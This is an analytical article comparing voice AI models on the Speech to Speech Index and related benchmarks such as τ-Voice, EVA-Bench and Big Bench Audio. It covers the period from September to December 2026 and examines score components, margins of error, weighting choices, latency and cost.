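The index doesn't include the banking score. If that score replaced τ-Voice, Extended Thinking would have 74.2 instead of 82.6. Other models would presumably drop too, so we can't infer much about the ranking from this. But the 82.6 is high partly because the tasks behind it are easier than those a bank would set. Google deserves some credit for publishing the 35.1% next to the 97.7%.

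### First place on EVA-Bench

The remaining result, first place on EVA-Bench, is for Gemini 3.8 Live. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the software company ServiceNow with 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare human resources, and company IT support. As in τ-Voice, a computer plays the caller and both sides communicate in audio.

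Each conversation gets two verdicts, one for accuracy and one for the caller's experience. To pass on either, the agent has to meet all three of its conditions:

| Verdict | What the agent must do | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Leave the database in exactly the right state | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | Keep to the policy and the facts | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | Pronounce codes, dates and amounts correctly | 0.95 |
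| Experience | Speak at the right moments | 0.8 |
| Experience | Move the conversation forward | 0.5 |
| Experience | Keep its answers short enough to follow by ear | 0.5 |

No part of the Speech to Speech Index directly checks the third condition. For example, an agent could rebook the correct flight and then read out a confirmation code with one wrong letter. τ-Voice would count that call as a success if the database was right, even though the passenger would have a useless code. EVA-Bench would fail the call because it uses a model that accepts audio to check the agent's speech.

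Bogavelli and colleagues also check the simulated caller. If it strays from its instructions or its voice garbles a detail, the software discards the conversation and runs it again. This happened in 12.0% of trials across four systems. The check is an advantage because Ray and colleagues had found that the simulated caller caused some of the failures in τ-Voice.

A system can lead on accuracy and trail on experience, so first place is a vaguer claim than it sounds. When Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems, none passed on both measures in more than half of its conversations, so even a top-ranked system on a test like that can have a modest score. Those results also don't directly show how Extended Thinking would perform. Its running commentary might lose it marks for brevity or stalling, although its stronger reasoning could help with accuracy.

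EVA-Bench shows another weakness of an average such as Extended Thinking's 68.6% on τ-Voice, which doesn't measure how consistently a system solves the same task. Bogavelli and colleagues ran every scenario several times and counted both the scenarios that a system got right at least once and those that it got right every time. On accuracy, the median gap between the two was 44 percentage points, so the typical system handled many requests correctly on some calls but not others. Artificial Analysis averages up to three trials of τ-Voice, and the same average could result from two different patterns. If Extended Thinking solves the same 68.6% of tasks in every trial, a business can learn which calls to give it. If it instead has a 68.6% chance of solving each task in each trial, it would solve only about 32% of them in all three.

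## How rival voice models compared in mid-September 2026

Extended Thinking led the Speech to Speech Index by only 1.1 points. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 second with 81.5. GPT-Live-1 is a voice model that works with a separate text model, in this case GPT-6 Astra.

Blake's article is the only source for the 81.5, and it contains at least one mistake. Blake credits both of Google's new models with the 82.6, although Gemini 3.8 Live scored only 74.5. The 81.5 is still believable because it fits Google's claim to first place and is close to the 83.2 that Artificial Analysis listed for the same pairing by mid-November.

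Grok Voice 2.0 was probably third. Its score of 81.3 comes from the November listing, but Artificial Analysis already had results for all four components in August, including votes from 648 Arena appearances. The only uncertainty is which Elo rating Artificial Analysis used in September. With the August rating, Grok would have scored 78.3 and ranked below another version of GPT-Live-1, which later scored 80.1.

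A few weeks earlier, Alibaba had been in the lead. Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1* gives 84.1 for Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus and 82.9 for Grok Voice 2.0. Both figures match the version 1.0 formula applied to the models' scores on Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench and τ-Voice, so they predate the August revisions. Qwen scores 69.5 under version 2.0, which takes account of its last place with Arena callers. Its earlier 84.1 is therefore on a different scale from Gemini's 82.6.

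### One model talks and another reasons

OpenAI added GPT-Live-1 to ChatGPT on 8 July, as *one model talks another one thinks* reported, and opened it to developers on 10 September, five days before Google's launch.

Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that earlier voice systems used a turn detector, a very small model that predicts when the caller has finished. If it signals too early, the system cuts the caller off, and if it signals too late, the reply feels slow. The large model can't start work until the detector has signaled. To solve this problem, OpenAI built GPT-Live-1 without a separate detector. A single model listens and speaks at the same time, and decides whether to answer, murmur "mhmm" or stay quiet.

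This voice model can pass difficult work to a second model, the backend. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) includes sample code that shows part of the process. Suppose that a caller asks a shop to exchange a jigsaw and correct the address on two orders:

1. The voice model decides that the request needs the backend and creates a delegation, a task with its own identification number.
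2. The developer's software sends the backend the request and the conversation so far.
3. The backend reads the shop's policy, makes the tool calls and writes a short reply. In OpenAI's sample, the instruction is to answer in two short spoken sentences.
4. The software returns the reply with the same identification number, and the voice model works it into the conversation.

The voice model can keep talking to the caller between the first and last steps. Google DeepMind also advertises this ability for Extended Thinking.

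The backend is a text model, so, like the middle stage of a cascade, it can't detect the caller's tone or tell when the voice model got a house number wrong. GPT-Live-1 differs from a cascade in using one model to handle the conversation, processing audio from both sides of the call and controlling the timing.

Developers can choose the backend model for GPT-Live-1, including one from another company. OpenAI suggests its model Luna for large numbers of simple calls, such as those about appointments, and Astra for complicated customer problems. Because the score depends on the backend, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-Live-1 twice, once with Astra at medium reasoning effort and once with Sol, another OpenAI model, at low effort.

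### Is a pair of models a fair rival?

The comparison is fair for a company choosing a voice agent, because callers notice whether the agent understands them and changes the right order, not how many models it uses. GPT-Live-1's index score is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know how well a single audio model can reason, since a large part of the score may come from the backend.

Replacing GPT-Live-1's backend, Sol at low effort, with Astra at medium effort raises its τ-Voice score from 59.3% to 74.5%, but its Big Bench Audio score rises only from 89.0% to 90.1%, which could be chance. Both Big Bench Audio scores are also below the 96.6% of OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-2, which does its own reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the voice model answers many of the puzzles without asking the backend, perhaps because a question about counting fruit doesn't seem to need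 help. The voice model could also leave out details the backend needs when it passes on a question, but that would probably lower the τ-Voice score too.

In version 2.0 of τ-Voice, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-Live-1's voice model extra instructions to leave reasoning and tool calls to the backend, and uses a different setting for the simulated caller. All other models get only the shared instructions and the standard caller. Both changes are Sierra's defaults for GPT-Live, and it seems reasonable to tell a two-part system to use both parts, but a developer who leaves those instructions out may get worse results. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis describes no such exception for version 1.0, the source of the 74.5%.

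OpenAI announced on 10 September that GPT-Live-1 with Astra ranked first on spoken customer-service tasks in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Artificial Analysis later published consistent results, with GPT-Live-1 scoring 5.9 points higher than Extended Thinking on τ-Voice, the hardest component of the index. Google's new model still ranked first on the index overall.

### Component scores

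The table below compares eight models. An asterisk marks a figure that appeared in a source from 19 September or earlier. All other figures come from the 16 November listing and may have been different at launch. Each Arena Score is four times the November index score minus the other three components, except for Extended Thinking's 74.9, which is converted from an Elo of 990.

| Model | Index | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Task Success Rate | Arena Score |
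|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 82.6* | 97.7%* | 68.6%* | 89.1% | 74.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 81.5*, later 83.2 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 87.4% | 80.8 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 81.3 | 97.2% | 56.5% | 94.6% | 76.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 80.1 | 89.0% | 59.3% | 90.9% | 81.2 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 77.3 | 98.8% | 47.6% | 87.1% | 75.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 75.2 | 95.8% | 45.7%* | 91.5%* | 67.8 |
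| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 91.7% | 30.1% | 93.2% | 83.0 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 69.5 | 99.2% | 54.6% | 77.8%* | 46.4 |

Eleven Realtime v1 Max, a native audio model from ElevenLabs, may not have been on the ranking yet. In August, the only ElevenLabs entry in the Arena was the company's cascaded system, which can't receive an index score. The new model's score of 77.3 would not have changed the top three.

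The three leaders had different strengths. GPT-Live-1 was best at complicated service calls and did well with callers, but it got 9.9% of the puzzles wrong, compared with 2.3% for Extended Thinking. Grok Voice 2.0 completed the largest share of the Arena's simple tasks. Extended Thinking led because none of its scores was very low, though it didn't come first on any of the four components in the table.

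### Timing, delay and price

The index leaves out three other measures on which the order was quite different. All of these figures come from the November listing:

| Model | Full Duplex Bench | Time to first audio | Cost per hour of input audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 91.9% | 1.35 s | $3.50 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 94.9% | 1.34 s | $5.83 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 95.1% | 0.70 s | $4.80 |
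| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 97.3% | 1.24 s | $4.47 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 94.1% | 0.57 s | $4.80 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 95.7% | 1.21 s | $10.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 1.18 s | $0.84 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 98.4% | 1.54 s | $4.42 |

Extended Thinking had the lowest timing score of the eight models. It was cheaper than all the others except Gemini 3.8 Live, and cost 40% less than GPT-Live-1 with Astra. Grok Voice 2.0 started answering in about half the time either of those two took. Grok or Gemini 3.8 Live would probably have suited a dental clinic that mostly takes bookings better than the two models at the top of the index.

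OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute, or $3.00 an hour, for GPT-Live-1's voice model, and the backend costs extra. The difference of $1.36 between the two entries is presumably due mostly to the backends. The difference would vary with the type of call, because a caller who only wants to know the opening hours may never need the backend.

The delays of the two GPT-Live-1 entries are a tenth of a second apart, even though Astra was set to reason more than Sol. The voice model may have answered most of the puzzles itself, so the backend hardly affected the average. Or it may have passed them to the backend and talked while it waited, in which case the measurement would have stopped at its first word, as it may for Extended Thinking.

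OpenAI also reported that GPT-Live-1 beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench. On Artificial Analysis's version, a 30-point gain is impossible because GPT-Realtime-2.1 already scores 95.7%, and GPT-Live-1 with Astra scores slightly lower, at 94.9%. The two companies must have measured different things. OpenAI's timing evaluations include background speech, remarks addressed to another person and the speed of replies, none of which Artificial Analysis scores in its four tests. GPT-4o Realtime had performed worst in those situations in 2025, so OpenAI may have made progress that Artificial Analysis's score doesn't capture.

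### The 97.7% was not a record

Google claimed first place on the Speech to Speech Index but apparently not on Big Bench Audio. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Live与Extended Thinking实时对话模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch, gives a rank for the index score of 82.6 but not for the Big Bench Audio score of 97.7%.

Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus already had a higher score, 99.2%, before Extended Thinking came out, assuming its timing and τ-Voice scores haven't changed. Qwen's 84.1 on version 1.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced in August, was an average of three test scores, so they added up to about 252.3. Subtracting 98.4 for timing and 54.6 for τ-Voice leaves 99.3 for the third test, which matches the listed 99.2% allowing for rounding.

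Extended Thinking was therefore second at best, and possibly third. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime, which was already in the Arena in August, is listed at 98.7% in November. StepFun's Step-Audio R1.1, the leader in May, scored 97.6%, one question behind Extended Thinking.

Qwen got about 8 of the 1,000 questions wrong and Extended Thinking about 23. A gap that large would be unusual if the two models were equally good.

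### A lead smaller than the margin of error

Each component of the index is a measurement on a limited number of questions, tasks or calls. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

Extended Thinking scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio's 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. The other components have much wider margins. The estimates below assume about 300 judged calls per model for Task Success Rate and an uncertainty of 28 Elo points, both typical of the Arena in August.

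| Component | Extended Thinking | GPT-Live-1 (Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 97.7 ± 0.9 | 90.1 ± 1.9 |
| τ-Voice | 68.6 ± 3.2 to 5.5 | 74.5 ± 5.1 |
| Task Success Rate | 89.1 ± 3.5 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |
| Arena Score | 74.9 ± 3.0 | 80.8 ± 2.5 |

Extended Thinking's margin of error on τ-Voice is a range because its score appears to average three trials of the same 278 tasks. The margin is 5.5 points if the model solves the same tasks every time and 3.2 points if its successes vary randomly between trials.

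Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-Live-1's τ-Voice score rests on a single trial. At launch, GPT-Live-1 needed another 4.4 points on τ-Voice, or about 13 more of the 278 tasks, to match Extended Thinking in first place. A second trial's score could easily have been that much higher or lower.

Combining the four margins (the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by four) gives a margin of between 1.4 and 1.8 index points for Extended Thinking and about 1.8 for GPT-Live-1. The margin for the difference between the two models is then about 2.3 to 2.5 points, at least twice the 1.1-point lead.

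Both models faced the same puzzles and service tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this calculation allows. But both were new and may have had fewer Arena calls than the older models. Artificial Analysis published its first ratings for the Qwen Audio models after fewer than 190 appearances each, with margins of error of about 40 Elo points. Extended Thinking was more likely than not the better of the two on this index, but the evidence was weak. The same is true of its 1.3-point lead over Grok Voice 2.0.

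Extended Thinking's 8.1-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Live is well outside such margins. The index could reliably separate models above 80 from those in the mid-70s, but it couldn't reliably rank those above 80.

### Other weights, other winners

More testing would narrow the margins of error, but the ranking would still depend on how much each component counts. The next table recalculates five models' scores from the November figures. Two columns each leave out one component and average the other three.

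| Model | Index 2.0 | Without Big Bench Audio | Without τ-Voice | Version 1.0 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Thinking | 82.6 | 77.5 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 83.2 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 89.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 68.8 | 89.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 69.5 | 59.6 | 74.5 | 84.1 |

Excluding Big Bench Audio from the Speech to Speech Index, GPT-Live-1 leads Extended Thinking by 3.4 points. On the November figures, Extended Thinking would come out ahead only if Big Bench Audio made up at least 31% of the index, instead of 25%.

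GPT-Live-1 would probably have led in September even without Big Bench Audio, although its component scores from then aren't available. Its index score of 81.5 is the average of four scores, which therefore totaled 326. If it already had 90.1 on Big Bench Audio, the other three averaged 78.6. If its later improvement came entirely from Big Bench Audio, they averaged 80.9. Both averages are higher than Extended Thinking's 77.5.

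Google's first place therefore depends on Big Bench Audio, the component that is probably least relevant to a customer-service call. The leading models were already scoring close to the maximum on it by May, and GPT-Live-1 fell behind because its score was unusually low for a leading model. A company that wants an agent to change orders could reasonably ignore that weakness, but 99 wrong answers in a thousand would be a serious drawback in a spoken tutor for logic or arithmetic.

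If τ-Voice is left out instead, Grok Voice 2.0 ranks first and Gemini 3.8 Live a close second, because both handle the Arena's simple tasks well. Extended Thinking drops to third among these five, and GPT-Live-1 to fourth. The two September leaders ranked highest because they did well on difficult service calls, which relatively few businesses may need a voice agent to handle.

The June formula gives GPT-Live-1 a lead of 0.4 points, because it uses Full Duplex Bench instead of the two Arena components and GPT-Live-1 scores three points higher on timing. That lead is also too small to show which model is better. The choice of formula matters far more for Qwen, which is within 2.4 points of the top under the June formula but more than 13 points behind under the formula Artificial Analysis adopted in August.

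## October to December 2026: other models pass both scores

Extended Thinking held first place on the Speech to Speech Index for less than a month. On 14 October, SpaceXSI released Grok Voice 3.0, which scored 86.9 (Riley, 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index*). GPT-Live-1 was second with 83.2, up from the 81.5 Blake reported on 19 September, and Extended Thinking was third with 82.6, the same score as at its launch.

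### Where GPT-Live-1's extra points came from

The reason for the increase isn't public. Artificial Analysis kept the same formula from August to December, so at least one of GPT-Live-1's component scores must have risen, unless Blake's figure was wrong or belonged to another setting of the backend model, Astra. A single component would have to rise by 6.8 points to add 1.7 points to the index. The table shows what each component's September score would have been if only that component had changed.

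| Component | Score in October | Implied score in September |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 90.1 | 83.3 |
| τ-Voice | 74.5 | 67.7 |
| Task Success Rate | 87.4 | 80.6 |
| Arena Score | 80.8 | 74.0 |

Big Bench Audio is the least likely explanation. GPT-Live-1 scores 89.0% with its other backend, Sol, and the two versions should be close if the voice model answers most of the puzzles itself. τ-Voice is a more likely explanation because its score rests on one trial, and GPT-Live-1 would have needed to solve only about 19 more of the 278 tasks in a new trial. The callers' votes could also explain it, but GPT-Live-1's Elo would have had to rise from about 982 to 1,050. That rise is within the uncertainty Artificial Analysis accepts when it first publishes a rating, although the index is supposed to freeze that rating.

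GPT-Live-1's new lead over Extended Thinking was only 0.6 points, well inside the margin of error.

### Grok Voice 3.0 beats Extended Thinking on every component

Grok Voice 3.0 had a much clearer lead. The table compares it with the September leaders and two later models from the voice AI company Phonic. The Arena Scores are calculated from published figures and could be off by a few tenths.

| | Extended Thinking | GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | Grok Voice 3.0 | Phonic 1 (High) | Phonic 1.1 (High) |
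|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 82.6 | 83.2 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Big Bench Audio | 97.7% | 90.1% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| τ-Voice | 68.6% | 74.5% | 71.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Task Success Rate | 89.1% | 87.4% | 94.8% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Arena Score | 74.9 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |

Grok leads Extended Thinking by 4.3 points: 1.9 from callers' preference and 1.4 from task success in the Arena, 0.8 from τ-Voice, and 0.2 from Big Bench Audio. Because Grok scores higher on all four components, it would lead under any weighting. Grok also scores 97.0% on Full Duplex Bench, against 91.9% for Extended Thinking, so it would have led under the June formula as well.

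SpaceXSI advertised Grok Voice 3.0 as cheaper than other frontier models, and it is cheaper than its OpenAI rivals. According to Riley, a Big Bench Audio question costs about 2.5 cents on Grok, 3 cents on GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents on GPT-Realtime-2.1. But Artificial Analysis lists Extended Thinking at $3.50 per hour of input audio and Grok at $4.80, which implies that the same question costs about 1.8 cents on Google's model. Grok does respond faster, with its first sound after 0.81 seconds compared with 1.35 for Extended Thinking.

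SpaceXSI also has results from real customers, which the index lacks. Its voice agent answers about 20,000 calls a day for Starlink, the satellite internet service, and Riley reports the company's estimate that it resolves roughly 70% of them without human help. That figure isn't comparable with a Task Success Rate, because a caller can hang up satisfied, as Mei Patel did, even though the agent never changed their order. Nobody outside the company can check how many of the 70% ended that way.

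Developers whose software requested SpaceXSI's "latest" voice model were switched to version 3.0 automatically. Most of them probably got a better model by these scores, but a company that had tested its agent on Grok Voice 2.0 was now running it on a model it hadn't tested.

### Phonic 1 leads the index but not the callers' vote

Phonic 1 took first place on 29 October with 87.1, only 0.2 points more than Grok. Its 4.5-point lead over Extended Thinking came from τ-Voice (2.8 points), task success (0.8), preference (0.6) and Big Bench Audio (0.3).

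In the 16 November listing, Phonic 1 was first on the index but seventh among native models for caller preference, with an Elo of 1,012. It fell to eighth for preference over the next ten days. Callers' favourite was still Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at Minimal, which fails a quarter of its Arena tasks. Based on the November ratings, people would be expected to choose it over Phonic 1 about 61% of the time.

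Phonic 1 therefore ranks first because of its score on τ-Voice, which uses simulated customers. On the average of the other three components, Grok Voice 3.0 leads with 92.0 and Phonic 1 has 89.5. Phonic 1 has no published result on Full Duplex Bench, so it couldn't have appeared on the index before the August revision.

Phonic 1.1 was on the leaderboard by 26 November with a score of 89.1. Its Elo of 1,053 was higher than Phonic 1's and tied it with Grok Voice 3.0 for fourth place in preference, but it took 0.80 seconds to start talking, up from 0.61 for Phonic 1. On τ-Voice it completed about 230 of the 278 tasks, compared with about 191 for Extended Thinking.

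Its 82.8% is close to the 85% that GPT-5 achieved in Ray and colleagues' text version of those tasks. At that time, the best voice agent scored 38% under realistic conditions. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in their callers and audio, but the gap between voice and text on this kind of work had narrowed considerably within a year. τ-Voice therefore had fewer hard tasks left.

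### Two wrong answers in a thousand

By late November, Gemini's 97.7% on Big Bench Audio ranked ninth, and it had never been a record. StepFun's StepAudio 3 Realtime scored 99.7%, with three wrong answers, and Ming-3.0-audio-flash, from the Chinese company Ant Group, scored 99.8%, with two. Neither model had an index score because neither had results from τ-Voice or the Arena.

StepAudio 3 gets 21 more questions right than StepFun's earlier Step-Audio R1.1, but takes an average of 8.83 seconds to start its reply, over seven seconds longer. Such a high score doesn't seem to require that delay, since Ming starts after 1.12 seconds and did slightly better.

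Oddly, StepAudio 3 also has the highest Full Duplex Bench score, 98.9%. If the four timing tests count equally, it must have answered at least 95.6% of finished turns. The original recordings leave only five seconds of silence for a reply. Either Artificial Analysis allows more time or, more likely, the model answers ordinary remarks much faster than logic puzzles.

The test can no longer identify a better model at the top. A new model that answered all 1,000 questions correctly would beat Ming on two questions, StepAudio 3 on three and Phonic 1.1 on five. Even a five-question lead is too small to rule out luck. When two equally good models disagree on five questions, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the same one is right every time, and statisticians usually want that chance to be below 1 in 20. With so few errors left, a badly read recording or a mistake by the judge model could also decide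 first place.

Big Bench Audio can still reveal a weakness in a model. GPT-Live-1 got 99 questions wrong, which puts it 2.4 index points behind Phonic 1.1 on this component alone. By comparison, the top three models on the index are within a quarter of a point of one another.

### τ-Voice 2.0

In November, Artificial Analysis added a new version of the customer-service test to its leaderboard. It keeps the airline, retail and telecom domains but changes the tasks and the caller:

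| | τ-Voice 1.0 | τ-Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom | 50 in each domain |
| Model playing the caller | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, at low reasoning effort |
| Caller's voice | seven profiles, most with strong accents | two designed voices |
| Score | average of up to three trials | average of three trials |

Artificial Analysis says scores from the two versions aren't comparable. A score could drop from 70% to 60% because the tasks are harder, or rise because the simulated caller explains the problem better. If the caller contradicts its instructions, the new test also discards the call and runs it again, up to three times. This should remove some failures the agent didn't cause.

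Having fewer tasks makes each result less certain. For a model that solves the same 68.6% of tasks every time, the margin of error grows from 5.5 to 7.4 points. The change of voices may matter more. In Ray and colleagues' experiment, accents lowered scores more than noise or interruptions did, and Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether either of the new voices has an accent. A company whose callers have a range of accents might learn more from the old test.

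### τ-Entity

A third test from the same family, τ-Entity, checks only whether a voice agent can take down one detail correctly. The agent phones a customer on behalf of a clinic, a garage or a hotel to get a detail missing from a record, such as an email address, a medication or an appointment time. It has four minutes and decides for itself whether to ask for a spelling or read the answer back.

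The 200 tasks cover ten kinds of detail at two levels of difficulty. Each runs three times, once with regular audio, once with heavy noise on the line and once with heavy distortion of the caller's speech. The agent gets credit only if it records the right value all three times. If it took down an email address correctly twice but heard an "n" as an "m" on the noisy line, it would fail the whole task.

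This makes the scoring look harsh. An agent that is right on 90% of calls under each condition would score 90% if it always failed on the same details, but only 73% if its mistakes were random. Strict scoring is appropriate because a nearly correct email address is useless. Misheard names and emails also caused many of the failures in τ-Voice, and τ-Entity tests for that problem separately from the reasoning that follows.

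### A new formula in December

The index has adopted τ-Voice 2.0 but not τ-Entity. For a time the two versions of τ-Voice appeared side by side. Artificial Analysis was already charting version 2.0 on 23 November, but its summary table and the index still used the old scores, including Extended Thinking's 68.6%. The change came in December with version 2.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology, describes as of 5 December. Version 2.1 still gives four components a quarter of the weight each:

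- τ-Voice 2.0 replaces τ-Voice 1.0.
- Artificial Analysis has refitted all the Arena results, so Arena Scores and Task Success Rates have changed.
- Big Bench Audio results stay as they were.

Google's index score of 82.6 was therefore calculated with a formula that is no longer in use, but its 97.7% on Big Bench Audio is still valid. Extended Thinking needs a valid τ-Voice 2.0 result to stay on the index. It is unclear whether it has one, because the last summary table before the change listed only its old score.

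The older figures give some idea of how the change could affect the order. If the live Elo ratings of 26 November and the Task Success Rates are held fixed, then to draw level, Extended Thinking would have to beat Phonic 1.1 by about 15 points on τ-Voice 2.0 and Grok Voice 3.0 by about 16. It trailed them by 14 and 3 points on version 1.0, so a return to first place looks very unlikely. Its position against GPT-Live-1 is much less certain. GPT-Live-1 would need to beat it by about 3.5 points on version 2.0 to stay ahead, and led it by 5.9 on version 1.0.

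### The last ranking before the change

The latest dated ranking is from 26 November, when Artificial Analysis was still using version 2.0 of the index. These were the first nine:

| Rank | Model | Index | Time to first audio | Cost per hour of input audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phonic 1.1 (High) | 89.1 | 0.80 s | $4.20 |
| 2 | Phonic 1 (High) | 87.1 | 0.61 s | $4.20 |
| 3 | Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 0.81 s | $4.80 |
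| 4 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 1.34 s | $5.83 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 82.6 | 1.35 s | $3.50 |
| 6 | GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 80.1 | 1.24 s | $4.47 |
| 7 | Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 77.3 | 0.57 s | $4.80 |
| 8 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 75.2 | 1.21 s | $10.75 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 1.18 s | $0.84 |

Grok Voice 2.0 scored 81.3, which would have put it sixth, but Artificial Analysis had taken it off the list. Extended Thinking was the cheapest of the top eight and the slowest to start talking, though only by a hundredth of a second. The leaderboard had no Google voice model newer than the two released in September.
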